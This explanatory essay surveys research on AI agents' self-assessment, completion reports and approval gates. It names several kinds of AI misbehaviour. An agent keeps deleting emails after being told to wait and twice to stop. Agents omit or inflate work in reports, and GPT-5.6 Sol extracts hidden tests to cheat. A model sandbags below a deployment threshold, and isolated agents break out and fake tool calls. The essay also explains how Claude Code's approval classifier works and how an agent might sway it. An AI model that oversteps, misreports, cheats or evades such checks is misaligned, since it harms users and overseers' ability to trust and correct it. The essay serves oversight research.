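Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If an agent says "80%" on many tasks and is well calibrated, it succeeds on about 80% of them. Suppose an agent gives these estimates on 100 tasks:

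| Stated chance of success | Tasks | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 40% | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The agent's average estimate is 60% and it succeeds on 40% of the tasks, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers often report the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group the estimates into bands, find the gap between stated and actual success in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. This agent's error is 0.20. Researchers also use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and this agent scores 0.24.

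Suppose a second agent also succeeds on 40 of the 100 tasks but estimates a 40% chance of success every time. Its calibration error is zero, but its estimates are useless for deciding which tasks to ask about. Both agents have a Brier score of 0.24, so that score doesn't distinguish them.

The second agent lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher estimates to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The first agent scores 0.71 and the second 0.5. The first agent is more useful because a deployer who knows its record can correct its estimates, reading 80% as 60% and 40% as 20%. No similar correction would make the second agent's estimates distinguish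 successes from failures.

### Agents overestimate their success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software repairs graded by automated tests. A coding agent attempted each repair, and a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success, so one copy of the model was judging another. The estimating agent could read the code but not run it. It made some estimates before the work started and others after it was finished. It reviewed finished work with either an ordinary prompt or one that told it to look for bugs.

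| Model | Actual success | Stated before the work | Stated after ordinary review | Stated after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

(Some of the stated figures are sums of rounded numbers and may be a point out.)

All three models were badly overconfident, which is more dangerous than being underconfident. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%.

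The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. AUROC after ordinary review ranged from 0.51 to 0.58. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the agent had less information. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be chance. If they are real, a likely explanation is that seeing plausible code reassures the reviewer. On one task where the repair failed, the reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. When told to look for bugs, it noticed that another part of the program would drop the new field before anyone saw it, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

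The search for bugs therefore looks like a cheap improvement, at $0.52 a task instead of $0.23, but some of the gain may be superficial. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered the estimates by about the same amount on good and bad repairs, so it did not make the model any better at telling them apart. A simple statistical correction to the original estimates reduced the calibration error much further, from 0.42 to 0.01, but that does not help separate good repairs from bad ones either. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on the bad repairs, as they should, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

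These models are no longer the strongest available, so the gaps may have changed. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports the newest figures. It tested how well three models could predict their own success on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 15 on a harder set. Two small models overestimated theirs by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

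A stronger model on easier tasks will look less overconfident even if it makes much the same prediction for every task, so GLM-5.2's smaller gap does not necessarily mean that agents now judge their own abilities better. GLM-5.2 completed 73% of the easier tasks, so it could not have overestimated its success rate by more than 27 points. Gemini 3 Pro, which had a success rate of 22%, could have overestimated by up to 78 points, and its estimate before starting work was 77 points too high. All three models that Suvarna and colleagues tested also lowered their predictions on the harder set by less than their success rates fell.

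### Confidence during a task

When an agent is deciding whether to ask for approval, the confidence estimate that matters most is the one it makes partway through a task, just before a risky step. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic work through 499 software repairs and asked them after every tool call how likely they were to succeed. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

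Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend when they asked for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell in 97% of runs, and its average estimate at the three-quarter point was 17%, well below its true success rate. But confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so an agent that stopped to ask whenever it lost confidence would have been about as likely to interrupt a run that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail.

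The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The prompt's wording may also matter, since Kaddour and colleagues told the model to consider signs of confusion. A number that depends this much on the prompt's wording is an unreliable basis for a fixed threshold.

None of these studies measures exactly what the asking rule depends on. They count a task as a success if it passes its tests, but an agent can pass every test while deleting something that the tests don't check. The success rates are also mostly between 20% and 75%, far from the one-in-2,500 chance that decides the folder example. Models that misjudge a 22% chance as 77% are probably inaccurate about rare disasters too, but that is an extrapolation from these experiments.

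### Do bad estimates lead to bad decisions?

An agent might state a poor estimate and still act sensibly, for instance if the stated number doesn't affect its decisions. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine small programming contracts. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and a model could decline. They chose the contracts so that a model could do about half of them, which meant accepting everything would earn nothing on average. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

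The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted too much work and then failed at it. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior over the nine contracts and made a profit of about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more and was accepting about half by the fifth contract. Its profits rose because it had become more cautious about all contracts, not because it had become better at picking the ones it could do.

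This suggests that the estimate needs fixing more than the decision rule does. It also suggests showing agents their past failures, a crude remedy that helped only some of the models and left all of them somewhat overconfident. Making agents more cautious in general works less well for asking than it did for the contracts, because they ask more needless questions and people then answer less carefully.

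### Training agents to predict failure

Training might produce better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step its confidence that the whole task would succeed. The reward was based on the Brier score. If the true chance of success is *p* and the agent states *c* (here its confidence, not the cost of asking), the average squared error is

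*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term on the right doesn't depend on what the agent states, and the first is smallest when *c* = *p*. The training therefore pushes the stated confidence towards the true chance, because overstating or understating that chance reduces the reward.

In a text-based game of household chores, this cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate. The agent learned to recognise at the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling whether its current attempt at a given task was going wrong. An agent with only the first skill can hand over a hard task at the start, but partway through an easy task it may not notice that it is about to delete the wrong folder.

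The experiment used an old, small model and one training run for each version of the reward in the live game. Games also give reliable feedback on whether the player has won, whereas people in an office may take weeks to find out that a deletion was a mistake.

Another approach is to estimate confidence from outside the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, describes agents' overconfidence in failed runs as "a fundamental barrier" to high-stakes use. It proposes a simple statistical model that predicts success from features of the agent's whole run. On eight benchmarks, it reports that the model is better calibrated than strong alternatives and better at telling successes from failures. The agent doesn't need to state its doubts, but the model still relies largely on what the agent chose to do and write.

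Better self-knowledge can also help agents do harm. Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence hampers agents with harmful aims. An agent carrying out a cyberattack, for example, risks detection whenever an action fails, and one that can predict its failures can avoid them. Training agents to predict their failures also does not make a strategic agent ask before acting, since it could estimate a risk correctly and deliberately keep quiet.

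### How often Claude Code asks

The best evidence on whether agents ask for clarification in ordinary use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked questions more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) reports that users interrupted only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones.

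The increase is encouraging, and Anthropic takes it as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. The company says it trains for this by putting Claude in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of making an assumption. But it also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the results. Claude classified the sessions, and the researchers could not check its work against the underlying data for privacy reasons, though they compared its classifications with internal data where they could.

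A larger problem is that complexity is not the same as risk. Writing a compiler is complex, but a bad attempt may waste only an afternoon, while deleting a volume is risky and takes one command. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine task, so an agent that asked mainly when the work was hard might not have asked in that case.

Claude's reasons for stopping support the same conclusion. In a separate sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of Claude's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% were to clarify a vague request and 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access. Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. This is a share of stops rather than of risky actions, so it doesn't show how often Claude went ahead when it should have asked. The figure might also be low because Claude Code's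 software holds actions by default until the user approves them, so the model has less need to ask.

New users let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users still supervise, and they interrupt Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But an interruption usually comes after something has started to go wrong, which is too late if the action takes effect immediately. The agent's own decision to ask therefore matters much more in sessions without manual approval.

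A deployer who distrusts the agent's estimates can leave *p* out of the rule and require the agent to ask before every irreversible action. This may be practical if such actions are rare. Among nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, again by Claude's classification. The agent would still have to recognise an irreversible action, but that is probably easier than estimating a small probability. It would also have to follow the rule, and there is little systematic evidence on how reliably agents do so. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that each company used its own methods to test how well agents surface uncertainty, and that nobody had independently verified the results.

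### The inbox that an agent would not stop clearing

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their own accounts, to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent trashed and archived hundreds of messages. ASCII.jp's *メタの“AI安全性”責任者、AIエージェントにメールを全部消されそうになる* reproduces her post about it, dated 23 February, and reports that the agent had said it would trash everything from before 15 February that was not on a keep list.

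According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue twice ordered the agent from her phone to stop, using different words each time, but it carried on. She then ran to the computer where it was running and shut down its processes by hand.

Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the earlier text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says her instruction disappeared in the process. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox that was too small to expose the problem.

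The agent's own account doesn't fit this explanation neatly. When Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just restated the instruction, so the reply is poor evidence that the agent still had it while it was deleting. Compaction also may not be the only cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had already removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed something. Nor does compaction obviously explain why the agent ignored two new orders to stop.

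Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent meant to deceive Yue. It announced what it was going to delete and admitted it when asked. Better calibration might not have helped, because Yue had told the agent to wait every time rather than judge for itself when a question was worthwhile.

Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a message consisting only of the word "stop". If that is right, a one-word message would have triggered code that halts the agent, whereas her longer orders were text for the model to interpret. After the incident, the agent wrote her rule into a memory file that survives compaction. That deals with the forgetting, but the rule still works only if the agent obeys it. She had asked the agent to read messages and make suggestions, so read-only access to the inbox would have been enough.

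## How far can an agent's report of finished work be trusted?

Yue could see her agent deleting messages and ran to stop it. More often, a user hands over a task, does something else and comes back to a completion report. That report may be all they read before deciding whether to accept the work.

### Four kinds of false report

An agent's report can be wrong because of an honest mistake. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist before anything tried to use them. But the code discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user had restarted the server, seen the same errors and complained again. The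 agent had not tested its claim, but it had seen no results that contradicted it.

A report can also omit a problem. An agent with forty files to review might read thirty and present its findings without mentioning the other ten. Writing that it read all forty would be an inflated claim. Finally, the agent might cheat. An agent told to make a program pass a set of tests might find the expected answers and copy them into the program. Its report that every test passes would be accurate, but the program would work only on those tests.

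An honest mistake and an inflated claim can look identical in an agent's report. The difference is whether the agent had the information to report accurately, which an investigator can often learn from the record of its actions. Even a clear contradiction between the record and the report doesn't prove that the agent intended to deceive, because it may have lost track of what it had done during a long session.

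### Why training may favour overselling

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, often another AI model, scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more common. Suppose a finished job scores 1 and an honest report of a partly finished job scores 0.6. A false claim to have finished scores 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not. False claims then score higher on average than honest reports whenever the grader catches fewer than 40% of them. A grader that runs automated tests may well catch more than that. One that only reads a long research summary probably won't, and it is even less likely to notice a problem the summary omits.

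On easy tasks this pressure hardly matters, because the agent finishes the job and can truthfully say so. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, point out that finishing takes more work as tasks become harder or more tedious, while claiming to have finished still takes little effort. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a similar case, in which Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from a judging model but did not make the predictions more accurate.

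Smyth and colleagues also consider an explanation in which the graders are not at fault. If the training tasks were always easy enough to finish, the agent always both finished and claimed to have finished, so training didn't teach it which of the two was the goal. Better graders wouldn't fix that, but harder training tasks might. The researchers did not test either explanation.

### Greenblatt's experience with hard tasks

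In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that current models often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. When he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its output. It tended to skip the harder parts, where it was more likely to fail and where a program could not easily check the result.

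The write-ups often had long lists of completed work, sometimes with check marks. If the agents mentioned a gap at all, they might list it as a limitation without making clear that they had skipped part of the task. On very difficult tasks, the agents also cheated fairly often without clearly disclosing it. Other AI models that reviewed the work sometimes accepted the write-ups, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for exactly that type of cheating.

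Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. When he asked whether the model had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also suggests that the model could have included the gap in its report. He suspects this behavior comes from a collection of habits that scored well in training, mainly because grading was poor on tasks that are hard to check, rather than from a deliberate plan to sabotage the work, though he calls this view speculative.

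His account is based mostly on his own use of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and on other people's impressions. He often runs agents unsupervised for long periods on work that is very difficult or hard to check, and he expects much less of this behaviour when somebody works closely with an agent on ordinary software. He also estimated a chance of about 70% that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year. Measurements on newer models are therefore more useful than his impressions, even if his impressions were accurate.

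### Measured rates

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure omissions and inflated claims. Each agent had to review a set of files, such as the code of a payment service or a batch of mathematical proofs, and report how it had scoped the review. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Every set of files fitted within every model's text limit, so no model had to skip a file for lack of room. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the model.

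Even by that generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how the agents described those incomplete reviews. The table's last three columns give shares of these reviews, for four of the models and for all twelve together.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a complete review | Omitted the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
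| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Grok 4.6 usually said nothing about the gap, so it admitted the gap no more often than Fable 5 did. Counting only explicit false claims would have made Grok 4.6 look by far the most honest of these four.

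The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users would know to look again.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegating parts of the review to other agents. Delegation led to more complete reviews but not to more honest reports of the incomplete ones. When agents delegated, 83% to 100% of the reports on incomplete reviews did not disclose the gap, depending on the model.

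These rates don't apply to agents in general. OverclaimBench has only five sets of files, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

Yang and colleagues give a better idea of ordinary use. They drew 435 work reports, one per session, from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work before it, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%). They counted claims that went beyond the evidence as well as false ones, so some of these claims may have been true. They also counted a harmless miscount the same as a false assurance that a fix was live. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents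 retracted after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, so companies with private code may see different rates.

Developers' own tests can make agents' reports look more trustworthy. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 (the document that reports a new model's test results) put its rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6%, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. This figure is second-hand and can't be compared directly with OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. Still, the two results suggest that a low rate on one kind of report is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

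Test results may also become less useful for predicting how models behave in ordinary use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

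### What it costs to count cheating as success

Cheating is hard to spot in a completion report because the result looks right. METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

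METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, and its estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on how it treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

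| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Taking every passed test at face value therefore gives Sol a time horizon about 24 times as long as METR's standard method does. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Dropping the runs with detected cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far longer than METR's tasks can reliably measure. The 11.3-hour figure could be too low, because Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, or too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. But METR believed, based on other test scores and the general trend, that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing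 models, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to believe.

OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. METR says the review did not lead it to change any of its conclusions.

### Training a model to confess

If graders reward reports that look good, a developer could ask for a second report and reward it only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a request, the model is told to write a confession. In it, the model must list everything the answer should have done, including what the request only implied, assess whether the answer did it, and note any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate grader scores the confession, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model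 that cheats and then admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that a model that tricks the first grader will not also deceive the second, which scores its confession. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes only 10% of the time, while a trick fools the first grader 50% of the time. Training will favour the trick. Suppose a false denial would also fool the confession grader 50% of the time. A true admission is easy to make and to verify, because the model can show exactly what it did. As long as the confession grader accepts true admissions more than half the time, the model earns more reward by admitting the trick than by denying it.

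OpenAI trained a model using a weak grader that was bad at counting words. One request was for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length, and the grader often accepted it. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, its reports of its own failures. These still became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly all of its failures.

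This reasoning works better for admissions than for denials. A grader can check an admission by looking at the fault it describes, but it has to examine the whole answer again to check a confession that nothing went wrong. A model that could predict which faults the grader would miss might get just as much reward by leaving them out of its confession.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, a rate of 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour. In almost all the cases it failed to confess, the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it did not realise it had made a mistake. Confessions may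 therefore expose omissions, inflated claims and cheating, but they can't be expected to reveal honest mistakes.

Barak and colleagues later repeated the analysis with an improved version of the training. On most tests, the trained model was more likely to admit that its bad behaviour had made it fail an objective. The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), in which the model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the threshold, the fact a developer would most need to know.

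The researchers also warn that a model may answer a confession's questions honestly but omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about. They tested how well a second model could find hidden influences on an answer using either the confession or the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Confessions helped in some cases, but in many the second model did worse with them than with the chain of thought. All these results come from the same team at OpenAI, which describes the original work as a small proof of concept, so the follow-up extends the first result without independently confirming it.

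### Checking the work without the agent's help

A company can have a separate system test the finished work, using tests that the agent can't edit, so that it can't pass by deleting a failing test. The agent shouldn't be able to read the tests either, since it may try to uncover hidden ones, as Sol did. Even good tests don't check everything. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". It had uploaded them to the wrong copy of the project, so the update the user had asked for was still missing.

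System records can show whether an agent opened a file, ran a command or deployed a new version. They show what the agent had access to, but not what it noticed. In OverclaimBench, even when the model had received all the evidence for a planted defect, the agent failed to report the defect 16.8% of the time. A record may also describe the wrong thing. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a repair was "deployed and healthy" because of a health check of the previous version.

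Some agents also tamper with the records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the incident contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Reading full records takes time, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model found 59.7% when simply asked to look for them. About 9% of the claims FaithDetector flagged were faithful. The researchers warn that their annotations may share some of FaithDetector's errors.

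In a fresh rerun, someone installs the delivered version on a clean machine and uses it as a customer would. This catches work that succeeded only because of something on the agent's own machine. One agent had tested a plugin with a stand-in for part of the real program and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. The rerun needs new inputs, because a program that has the expected answers copied into it will pass the old tests again. It covers only the conditions that the tester thinks to try, and it won't show what else the agent did, such as deleting a file in another project.

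A file review produces nothing that a manager can run to check it, but the manager can plant a known defect beforehand, as Smyth and colleagues did, and see whether the report mentions it. Finding that defect doesn't prove that the agent read the other files. A company can't check that a refund went through by repeating it, so it has to look at the bank's record. The record will show the amount and the recipient, but not whether the vase the customer was refunded for was really broken.

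## Is approval by a person or a second model an external limit?

An approval gate holds an action until a person or a second model permits it. Only the hold is an external limit, because the decision to permit the action may still depend on the agent. For example, a shop that can't verify a refund afterwards can require approval before the money moves. But if a manager approves a $140 refund because the agent wrote that the customer had sent a photo of a broken vase, she is trusting the agent's account as much as if she had read it in a completion report.

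### Which actions have to wait

Some approval gates enforce a fixed rule, while others work only if the agent chooses to ask. *Agent approvals & security* explains that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the computer's operating system enforces. Commands there can't use the network or write outside the user's working folder. Codex has to request approval to go further, and if it tries without asking, the command fails. By contrast, Summer Yue's order to OpenClaw to wait worked only if the agent chose to stop.

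A fixed rule can still miss some destructive tools. Codex always needs approval to use an outside tool whose maker has labelled it destructive, but that rule doesn't cover a destructive tool without the label.

### How closely people read the requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post gave 93%. These figures are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reviewing model at OpenAI approves about 99% of the requests it receives, yet it rejected 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans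 Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts, though they may also reject plans as a matter of taste.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than people who did not (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and face more prompts. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

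Many users also approve actions in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that permits some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. A rule that permits any Python program permits almost everything, since such a program can delete files or send them elsewhere. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

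Approval prompts often leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 incident reports and counts user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

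### One dangerous command put to 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured inattention directly in a controlled study of 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor ran the sessions in an environment built for the study, so nobody was working on their own code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, a model that permits or blocks actions in the user's place, judged the same commands.

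| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

(Anthropic gives the totals blocked and the two cells where the tester and classifier disagreed. The rest follows by subtraction.)

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers, but it is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

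The 13.6% probably understates what developers would catch in their own projects, because a tester has little to lose in somebody else's test environment and may not know which files matter there. Anthropic also makes the classifier, and it published the study in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the classifier would probably still do better in a fairer test than people who are clicking through dozens of prompts.

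Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm.

People do much better with a short list of requests in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of these. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 people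 in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have wanted it to.

A second group judged only the ten actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven that went too far, and blocked 53.9%. So shortening an already short list did not make people stricter. A third group wrote standing rules in advance but chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them.

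### How Anthropic's classifier decides

A second model is now the usual approver in Claude Code. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards.

Suppose a user asks Claude to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a project's code), and Claude issues a command to delete a batch of them from a shared server. As Anthropic describes the process, the software first checks the action against a list of actions that need no review. The list includes reading and searching files and anything the user's own rules permit, unless a rule is so broad that it would let almost any program run. The software also allows edits to files inside the project, because people can review those through version control. The deletion fits neither exemption, so it goes to the classifier.

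The classifier is a language model with written instructions (originally Claude Sonnet 4.6). It checks the action against more than twenty rules on what to block, then against a few exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. Anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Here it should confirm the block, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

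Claude then receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way without circumventing the block. That instruction is a cooperative safeguard, because the agent may instead look for another command that deletes the branches. The external limit applies after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, when the software stops the agent and asks the user for input.

Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes everything else the agent wrote, including its descriptions of its own commands. Otherwise the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision by claiming, for instance, that the branches are its own or that the user has already agreed. The agent also wrote the commands that the classifier sees, but these are what will actually run, rather than claims about it. Anthropic also removes tool results, because a file or web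 page may contain planted instructions. Without those results, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

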